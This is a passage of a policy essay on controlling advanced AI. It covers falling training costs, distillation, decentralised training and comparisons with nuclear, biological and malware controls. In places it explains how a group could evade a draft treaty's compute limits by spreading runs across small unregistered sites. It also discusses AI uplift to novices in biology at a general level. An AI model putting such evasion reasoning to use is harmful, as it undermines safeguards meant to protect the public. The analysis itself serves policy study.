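| Catch-up estimate, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 21 to 78 | 3.0 to 2.1 |

The range is wide, but even the lowest of these figures would bring the cost within an individual's reach in about ten years.

### The jump in 2026

Progress may have sped up since these estimates. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times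 as fast.

It would be wrong to put 7.1 into the formula, because the formula is for the fall in the cost of a fixed ability, and OpenAI's loss fell partly because the company spent more. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the jump mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it may have been using up two years of stored research and spare computing power at once. If so, the jump won't last. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the jump is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but grants is possible.

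Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

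Still, the jump could matter a great deal if much of it came from better methods that others can copy. In the extreme case where all of it did, and the logarithm of f rose in proportion, the 8.4 years would shrink to 1.2 at the old factor of three. Nobody has shown anything like that, but Pachocki thinks a rush of pretraining advances, many of them found by AI systems, is conceivable as early as 2027.

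### Inventing methods at home

Better methods don't have to come from large companies. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations that went into two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the papers that introduced them to estimate how much hardware the inventors had used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

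The transformer is the most striking case. Its inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, and their published experiments took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $28 today. The hardware needed to develop the most important idea in modern AI would have fit in McGinnis's garage. Other innovations need many chips at once, but only briefly. Developing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across chips, took almost no computation but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

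This is a problem for limits on compute. Scher writes that eight H100s are more than an average consumer owns but too few for any known method to detect reliably. The draft treaty, which lets people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them, would have allowed about half of the innovations Barnett studied.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model, so they understate the compute used. But the inventors mostly had plenty of compute and might have managed with less. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods is also roughly doubling each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a limit on compute would then slow research more than it would today.

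A cheap discovery doesn't necessarily help a small developer much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with one improvement removed at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas an earlier study had estimated that all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 reduced it by a factor of 22,000.

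They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. They extended this trend to the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2023. At that level, they attributed 88 per cent of the progress they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help mainly in large training runs.

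The transformer is a major example in both papers. A few people with cheap hardware could invent it, but only a developer with a lot of compute could get most of the benefit. If future advances are similar, training will get cheaper more slowly than the table suggests, because each advance will save less as the required run gets smaller. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.23 a year. At that rate, and with chips also getting cheaper, the cost of a training run would fall from $100 million to $10,000 in 8.7 years.

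This conclusion is uncertain, partly because it extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stopped at about 10^18 FLOP. The experiments also held the training data fixed, although Ho suspects that better data explains a large part of recent progress, and good data may help small developers as much as large ones. The NanoGPT contest is also evidence against the conclusion. Volunteers made a tiny model train 33 times faster in about two years, or nearly six times faster per year, though some of that came from tuning everything to one model and one type of chip.

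### Copying a stronger model

Distillation can shorten the wait. In 2019, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the ability of a model called BERT with 3 per cent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. That would save about three years if costs fall threefold each year, or a year and a half if they fall tenfold. BERT classified text and did other simple tasks, so the saving may not hold for modern models.

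In a more recent mathematics experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, Google's Gemini generated the worked solutions. A thousand examples were enough to pass on a useful skill to a small model, even though nobody outside Google had Gemini's weights. But the small model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and the examples mostly trained it to reason for longer. They would probably help a model without that background much less.

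An outsider needs access to the stronger model, and its owner can limit that access by checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. Neither measure works on a published model. Anyone who can run Kimi K3 can have it answer as many questions as they like and train a smaller model on the answers. Generating a billion tokens of answers would take about 2×10^20 FLOP, or $150 at the table's rates. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the real cost might be $1,500 or more, which an individual could still afford.

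### Training across many sites

Decentralised training would let a group combine chips in different places instead of building a data centre that satellites could find. In an ordinary training run, chips exchange updates at every step, so they need very fast connections. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps between exchanges. In the original experiments, this cut communication by a factor of 500.

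In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It used up to 112 H100s on three continents. The training run took about 6×10^22 FLOP, or about 0.06% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. At full speed, 112 H100s would need 28 years to reach that threshold.

INTELLECT-1 is more of a problem for the draft treaty, whose limits are much lower. The treaty would require advance approval for a run of this size, but each machine that took part had only eight H100s, too few to need registering. A group could therefore carry out an unapproved run without any single site breaking the rule on chips. This is presumably why the treaty would also restrict research on decentralised training. Barnett warns that progress in such research could seriously undermine limits on large runs.

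Howard's network of gaming machines would be harder to assemble. With DiLoCo, every participant has to hold a full copy of the model and several extra numbers for each parameter, typically a total of 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters then needs 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of a large gaming card. Participants could divide the model among themselves, but they would then have to send much more data over home internet connections.

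### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help everyone, including the companies at the frontier, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where any given budget buys more capability than before.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on training, a hobbyist spends $10,000, and training then becomes ten times more efficient. The hobbyist can now do what used to cost $100,000, while the company, which still has 10,000 times as much compute, can do what used to cost $1 billion. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the company also gains more from each new method. It will therefore usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives governments some warning and time to prepare defences.

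This seems right about private individuals, but rich companies catch up with one another quickly. According to thezvi, Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test, close to that of the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of companies that can produce a dangerous model, and might publish or leak it, could therefore grow long before any hobbyist can afford to train one.

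The leading developers' better models protect people from some dangers more than others. In computer security, a defender with a better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker with a worse one exploits them. A better model does less against a biological weapon, because a deadly virus made with a weaker model's help is just as deadly even if a company has a much more capable one.

### How long each barrier lasts

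There is now hardly any financial barrier to building narrow models that cost about as much as CodonBERT. The main obstacles are finding the right data and knowing what to do with the results.

The barrier to a general ability disappears once a company publishes a model that has it. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that published models lag the best models by a few months at most. An attacker can then run a model like Kimi K3 for about $60 an hour, or much more slowly on a cheap computer. Smaller models that fit on a gaming card may have the same abilities within a year or so.

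If companies kept an ability to themselves and nobody stole or distilled it, the cost barrier would last for years. Suppose the ability costs $100 million to reach at first. A terrorist group with $1 million would have to wait 3.4 years if costs fell by a factor of 3.9 a year, or 1.8 years if they fell by a factor of 13. An individual with $10,000 would have to wait 6.8 years at the slower rate or 3.6 years at the faster one. These times assume the group has people who know how to train large models, and few groups do.

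An ability that first costs $10 billion would take longer to reach an individual, between 5.4 and 10.2 years at the same rates. Superintelligence might first cost that much, but nobody knows. The estimate is also least reliable for superintelligence, because a superintelligent system could find much cheaper ways to train another. If somebody steals the weights and puts them online, the wait ends immediately.

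## What nuclear and biological controls depend on

Governments have been trying to control nuclear and biological weapons for more than half a century. McGinnis, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons, while supporters of chip controls treat the history of nuclear control as a model. Biological weapons come up less often in this dispute, although they have more in common with software than nuclear weapons do.

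| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Little, since organisms multiply | AI chips, thousands for training and a few dozen for running |
| Visible facilities | Reactors and enrichment plants | Few, since a small laboratory is enough | Large data centres, but not small clusters |
| Cost | Usually billions of dollars | Perhaps $100,000 for an expert team to make a virus | At least $70 million to train a frontier model, $60 an hour to run a published one |
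| Skill | Large teams of specialists | A few people with long laboratory practice | Specialist teams to train a frontier model, one good programmer to run or alter a published one |
| Ease of copying | Easy for designs, impossible for material | Easy for anyone who can grow the organism | Almost free for code and weights |
| Capable actors | Nine armed states, and others that could make the material | Most states, possibly some small groups | Many companies for training, anyone with rented servers for running |
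| Civilian uses | Electricity, medicine, research | Medicine, farming, research | Almost every kind of work |

The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes an expert who put the cost for a small team of scientists to make smallpox in a laboratory at $100,000. That figure doesn't include the cost of turning the virus into a weapon.

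### Accounting for bomb material

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind. Enrichment plants use large numbers of centrifuges to raise that share to around 4 per cent for most power stations and around 90 per cent for bombs.

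Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Operators record how much nuclear material arrives at, leaves and remains at each site. Inspectors check these records, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits.

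How often the IAEA inspects a site depends on how much material a bomb takes. The agency works with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are above the physical minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium sites about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Moore says the system arguably has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon undetected.

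Inspectors also aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, such goals are based on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb and needs only to convert the material.

A related measure for states with enrichment plants is breakout time, which Sastry and colleagues define as the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. It depends heavily on the starting material, because most of the work comes early, when the plant has to remove nearly all the unwanted uranium. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant that could make one significant quantity from natural uranium in a year would need a little over three months starting from reactor fuel enriched to 3.67 per cent,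 and about four days starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

This is why inspectors worry about Iran. Before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stockpile contained 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

### The nuclear record

In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, according to the magazine Asterisk. Three of the eight (China, India and Israel) have them today. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. At the start of 2026, nine states had a total of about 12,187 warheads, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. North Korea is the only one of the nine that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty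 without nuclear weapons and later built them.

Inspections only partly explain why more states have not built nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that every state with a civilian nuclear industry is capable of producing fissile material. Germany and Japan had this capability but chose not to build a bomb, largely because the United States promised to defend them and because building one would have lost them allies. Few AI companies have a comparable reason for restraint, since a model that worries regulators is usually also a product.

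Inspectors have also missed undeclared programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recounts that Iraq ran an extensive secret weapons programme that came to light only in 1991, after the Gulf War. The IAEA had been checking what Iraq declared, which didn't include the programme. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that agree to it. More recently, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

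Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) nevertheless called the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and credited the agency with helping to reverse several violations, "including thus far in Iran". The claim about Iran now looks weaker, because the 2025 attacks ended continuous monitoring there and a second war began in February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that by November inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since September and could not rule out diversion. Routine inspections continue elsewhere. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

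All this effort goes into controlling material because governments lost control of the knowledge long ago. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and the laboratory's experts thought their design would work. Sastry and colleagues conclude from later cases that access to design information is often not enough to produce a bomb, and they note that nobody has carried out an act of nuclear terrorism.

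Allison and Herzog add that the final assembly of a weapon can happen in small laboratories, where outsiders are unlikely to see it. A rule against designing or assembling bombs in private would therefore be about as hard to enforce as a rule against writing code, but governments manage without one because private designers have no uranium.

SIPRI's figures add up to about 1,800 tonnes of fissile material (highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium), enough for many thousands of bombs. Only 170 tonnes of that is under international safeguards or monitoring. Most of the rest belongs to governments that already have nuclear weapons and guard it themselves. Fissile material is hard for anyone else to get because it has few owners, all with strong reasons not to lose any, and because any theft reduces the owner's stock.

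### Why biology is closer to software

Making a biological weapon does not require anything like an enrichment plant. Organisms reproduce, so a small sample can be grown into a large one, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines and food. A weapons laboratory can therefore be hard to tell apart from any other laboratory, even from the inside.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because legality depends on purpose, the same culture of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine institute and illegal in an army depot, which makes a violation hard for a visitor to recognise. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that no global agency inspects for compliance. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United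 States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching violators.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it began a huge expansion of its own weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

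This is probably the best historical support for Miller's fear of secret state AI programmes. A government ran a banned programme for well over a decade, with a staff far larger than any AI company needs. It also supports Scher's view that informants are the best tool against such programmes, though here the first important one took some 15 years to appear.

Inspectors might have shortened that, but the record of chemical weapons suggests they would not have solved the problem completely. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and its own inspectors, who by 2023 had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a programme, which inspectors thought they had eliminated by 2016. SIPRI reports that investigators later proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The inspectors could confirm that Syria had destroyed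 what it had declared, but its declaration was incomplete.

### Skill as a barrier

Terrorists have killed few people with biological weapons, even though making them takes so little scarce material. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that in the early 1990s had thousands of followers, a great deal of money and several members with scientific training. It tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody died, mainly because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. It had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

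Many experts attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't fully pass on in writing. Written instructions may say that cells should look healthy, but a beginner doesn't know what healthy cells look like. The Soviet programme had the same problem on a larger scale when it moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. The staff had the written procedures and help from experienced colleagues, but still took years to make the process work.

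Tacit knowledge protects people without anyone having to enforce it, but AI might remove this barrier by answering a beginner's questions as an experienced colleague would. AI systems certainly have the book knowledge. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those tasks were all on a computer, however, so they can't show whether somebody has the manual skills for laboratory work.

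In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual biological safety filters. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Staff gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory but no instruction.

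Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which is not a significant difference. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent), but that gap could also have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show things that are harder to follow in writing.

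The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The researchers had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI users also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

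Failures on the DNA task were partly due to bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill, since the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. More than half of the beginners could learn to grow cells from the internet, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

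The trial is also evidence about biology without AI. Nine of the 153 novices completed all three tasks in at most 156 hours of laboratory time. They had ready-made facilities, simplified tasks and a harmless virus, so none of them showed they could build a weapon. But a barrier that stops 94 per cent of beginners in two months will stop fewer of them in two years, and it is much weaker against a trained biologist. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades.

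Lack of skill may also be becoming less of a barrier to building nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog expect AI to help less experienced staff with design, and 3D printing to reduce the need for conspicuous factories. They also expect detection to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis, while the tools for hiding a programme improve steadily. Inspectors could therefore fall behind for years at a time, although a state would still need uranium.

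### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has one promising chokepoint in the supply of synthetic DNA. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, showing that a person could obtain a virus without a sample of it. But most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA from specialist companies, which can check what they are selling. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of orders and customers back to the reaction to the poliovirus experiment.

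Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check whether the customer is a genuine laboratory. Suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to set common standards, according to an open letter published by the trade magazine GEN. Membership is voluntary, and the consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. A buyer who wants to avoid screening could turn to the suppliers that make up the remaining fifth.

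In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order paused the policy in May 2025. When US senators proposed a compulsory system in January 2026, no country had a law requiring every supplier to screen. The bill would make suppliers verify their customers and look for "split orders", in which a buyer gets parts of a dangerous sequence from different companies. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, auditors would test suppliers by trying to trick them, and violations would cost a company up to $750,000. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

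Unusually, many of the companies want a screening rule. A DNA supplier writing in The Scientist asks for national standards with real consequences for firms that ignore them. A company that screens pays to do so and risks losing customers to competitors that don't, so a rule that binds them all removes its disadvantage. AI companies that test their models before release are in a similar position.

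Screening DNA orders cannot catch DNA that a laboratory makes for itself on a benchtop machine. The safeguard would have to be inside the machine, where the owner could try to disable it, a weakness shared with open-weight models. So far these machines make mostly short pieces of DNA, and few companies manufacture them, so regulators have more ways to control them than they have once a model is on the internet.

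### What AI has instead of uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. Both use expensive equipment to turn an input into something more powerful, which can be useful or dangerous. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data and does not end up in the finished model, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear products in one respect, because some steps in chip production depend on one company, while each of the nuclear-related products on the main export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Detectors at a port can pick up nuclear material, and inspectors can use radiation to measure what a container holds, but a box of AI chips looks much like a box of other electronics.

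Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue first that AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy and the atom's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. They write that more physics PhDs would also make it easier for countries to build weapons, but nobody regulates degrees as if they were weapons.

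AI's wide range of uses makes control more burdensome, because every restriction also affects harmless users. Klyman and Piliero argue that it makes inspection harder too. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check that enrichment stays below that level, but the same AI system can help one chemist with a medicine and another with a poison. This is a strong objection to controlling all AI, but a weaker one to controlling only the largest training runs, which a handful of companies carry out.

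Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They accept that a few firms dominate chip production but call this temporary, since Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. They also cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips.

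"No excludable input" seems too strong a claim for the present, since the smuggled chips amounted to about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and China still had far less than the United States. It is more convincing as a forecast. The 25 kg figure for uranium goes back to the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980 and has stayed the same because the physics of a bomb has not changed. If the amount had fallen threefold each year, which is the older estimate for AI training, inspectors would have been looking for about 100 grams after five years. If it had fallen tenfold each year, they would have been looking for a quarter of a gram.

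A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear and chemical treaties and proposes that experts revise the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. That would keep the rule up to date, but as the threshold fell, inspectors would eventually face the same problem as in biology, where a dangerous site looks like thousands of harmless ones.

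Their remaining objection is that the strategic value of AI grows gradually. A slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful, whereas having even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat a country. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be different if it gave its owner a lasting lead, but they regard it as unproven.

I think this objection partly works in favour of chip controls. A thief who took 3 per cent of the world's fissile material would have enough for thousands of bombs, so nuclear controls have to be almost perfect. Losing 3 per cent of AI chips is much less serious, as long as the value of chips grows gradually with their number. But gradual growth also leaves no obvious place to set a limit, and governments would have to agree on one while each gained something from going a little further. The nuclear treaty had the advantage that the United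 States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI rules on bodies that set safety standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Like Scherer's certificates, those standards do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, which is what nuclear controls are meant to do.

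The nuclear comparison fails most clearly for published weights. Sastry and colleagues, who otherwise find the comparison encouraging, say that nothing in the history of nuclear proliferation obviously corresponds to a release of weights. Someone with a published bomb design still has to obtain uranium, whereas someone who downloads weights already has the result of the expensive step, training, and can copy it without reducing the supply. The nearest parallel is a living virus, which can also multiply after release, but growing a virus takes skill.

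The timing of controls therefore matters more for AI. Nuclear safeguards developed over decades, mostly in response to crises such as the discovery in Iraq. Governments could learn this way because inspectors could return with better rules and count the uranium, but inspectors can't account for every copy of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

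## What laws against malware and hacking have achieved

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. Making it requires little hardware and no laboratory or controlled materials such as uranium. One person can write it at home and send it around the world in a day, so it is the closest precedent for dangerous AI code written in private. Governments have prosecuted people for spreading malware since the 1980s, and researchers have measured the effects of some of this enforcement.

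### Two worms

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate it hit about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed in 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to get into other people's computers, but not that he meant to damage them.

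The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000, also known as the Love Bug, arrived as an email attachment that looked like a love letter and reached tens of millions of computers. Investigators traced it to Manila within days, but its author, Onel de Guzman, escaped prosecution because the Philippines had no suitable law. The country passed a law against hacking and viruses a few weeks later but could not apply it to him retroactively.

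In both cases the authorities identified the author quickly, and the outcome depended on whether the country had a suitable law. But nobody knew either program existed until it was already spreading.

### Making the tools illegal

Morris was convicted under a law that punished breaking into computers. A law against hacking tools applies earlier, when somebody writes or publishes the code, which makes it more like a safety requirement on AI. The main international example is Article 6 of the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Budapest in 2001.

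The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty says criminal law should act "at the source", because people who want to break into computers need tools and their demand may create a black market. The treaty therefore requires countries to prohibit making, selling, importing or distributing a program that is "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as illegal access or damage to data. Collecting links to such programs can count as making them available. Possession is also a crime, though a country may choose to punish it only when a person has several of the items.

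Security staff use the same tools as criminals. A program that guesses passwords helps a thief, but it also helps an administrator find out which employees have chosen weak ones. The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program that could be used in a crime, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. They settled on programs made "primarily" for crime, and added that the accused must intend the program to be used in one. Tools for authorised testing or protection of a computer system are exempt. Countries may opt out of most of the article, as long as they prohibit the sale and distribution of passwords and access codes for breaking into systems.

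The treaty had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A later protocol, meant to help investigators get electronic evidence from abroad faster, had only four, one fewer than it needs to take effect.

In 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare an intrusion by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data. Feil Rechtsanwälte's *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007) reports that by September of that year the magazine TecChannel had filed a criminal complaint against the German government's computer security agency for promoting John the Ripper, a well-known password cracker.

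The German constitutional court (BVerfG) narrowed the offence in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), which held that the law covers only programs whose purpose is to commit one of those crimes. According to the ruling's central passage, quoted in slides from the CCC, a German hackers' association, somebody must have developed or modified the program with the intention of using it for crime, and there must be objective signs of that intention. A program's suitability for crime is not enough.

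Security researchers still consider the law a threat. A programmer who had found a flaw in software from the company Modern Solution was convicted of a related offence, unauthorised access to data. In 2024 the German justice ministry proposed a bill to draw a clear boundary between legitimate security research and crime, and to raise penalties for attacks on critical infrastructure (BMJ, 2024). But according to heise's *CCC*, the minister saw no need to change the offence on tools, because researchers would lack the necessary criminal intent once the other offences had been reformed. The government fell before parliament could pass the bill. In August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German society of computer scientists, still complained that the law keeps outsiders from reporting flaws responsibly, even as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report them.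 Guinchard (2022) proposes a defence for people who break the letter of such laws in the public interest.

The people who complain about the German law are identifiable, have employers, and want to obey it. A criminal who writes malware in secret has no reason to ask a court what the law means. Rules on code generally risk burdening people who try to comply more than those who don't, and this risk would apply to AI researchers who build dangerous capabilities into a model in order to study them.

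### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. Its lists had long included encryption, and in December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after European companies sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The negotiators tried to avoid restricting researchers by leaving intrusion software itself off the list. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or command it, and the technology for developing it. The last item turned out to be very broad, because it could cover a technical explanation of how to exploit a flaw. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore need a licence to tell the company about it.

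In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the agreement. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department withdrew the proposal, and the US government went back to negotiate. That autumn Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because the licensing had become too complicated. Researchers at the contest demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and security incident response from the controls. The US controls took effect only in 2022.

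Export controls had some effect on their intended targets. In 2016 the Italian government revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan. But the controls depend on how strictly each government applies them. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware abroad with its government's approval, and several customers used it against journalists. Export controls can restrict companies that sell code openly, but they did nothing about people who write malware for themselves.

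### The United Nations convention

The Budapest treaty never included Russia or China. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention meant for every country, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It covers attacks on computers, including malware, and some crimes committed with computers, such as online fraud. Under it, one country can ask another to preserve electronic evidence quickly while the formal request is pending, and a network of contacts is supposed to be available around the clock.

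By November 6, 2026, 95 parties had signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime but only three had ratified it, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). UNODC, the UN office responsible for the treaty, says it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. At three ratifications a year, reaching forty would take about 13 years, though ratifications often speed up once large countries join.

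The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have signed the convention, and Overheid.nl shows that Germany, Canada and India signed between June and September 2026. The United States has not signed.

The three countries that ratified the convention have already limited their commitments. Azerbaijan will criminalise minor offences involving hacking tools only if they cause serious harm. Vietnam accepts the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. A treaty like this would probably have helped in the ILOVEYOU case, where the Philippines was willing to act but had no law to prosecute under. It would help much less against a government that protects its hackers, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

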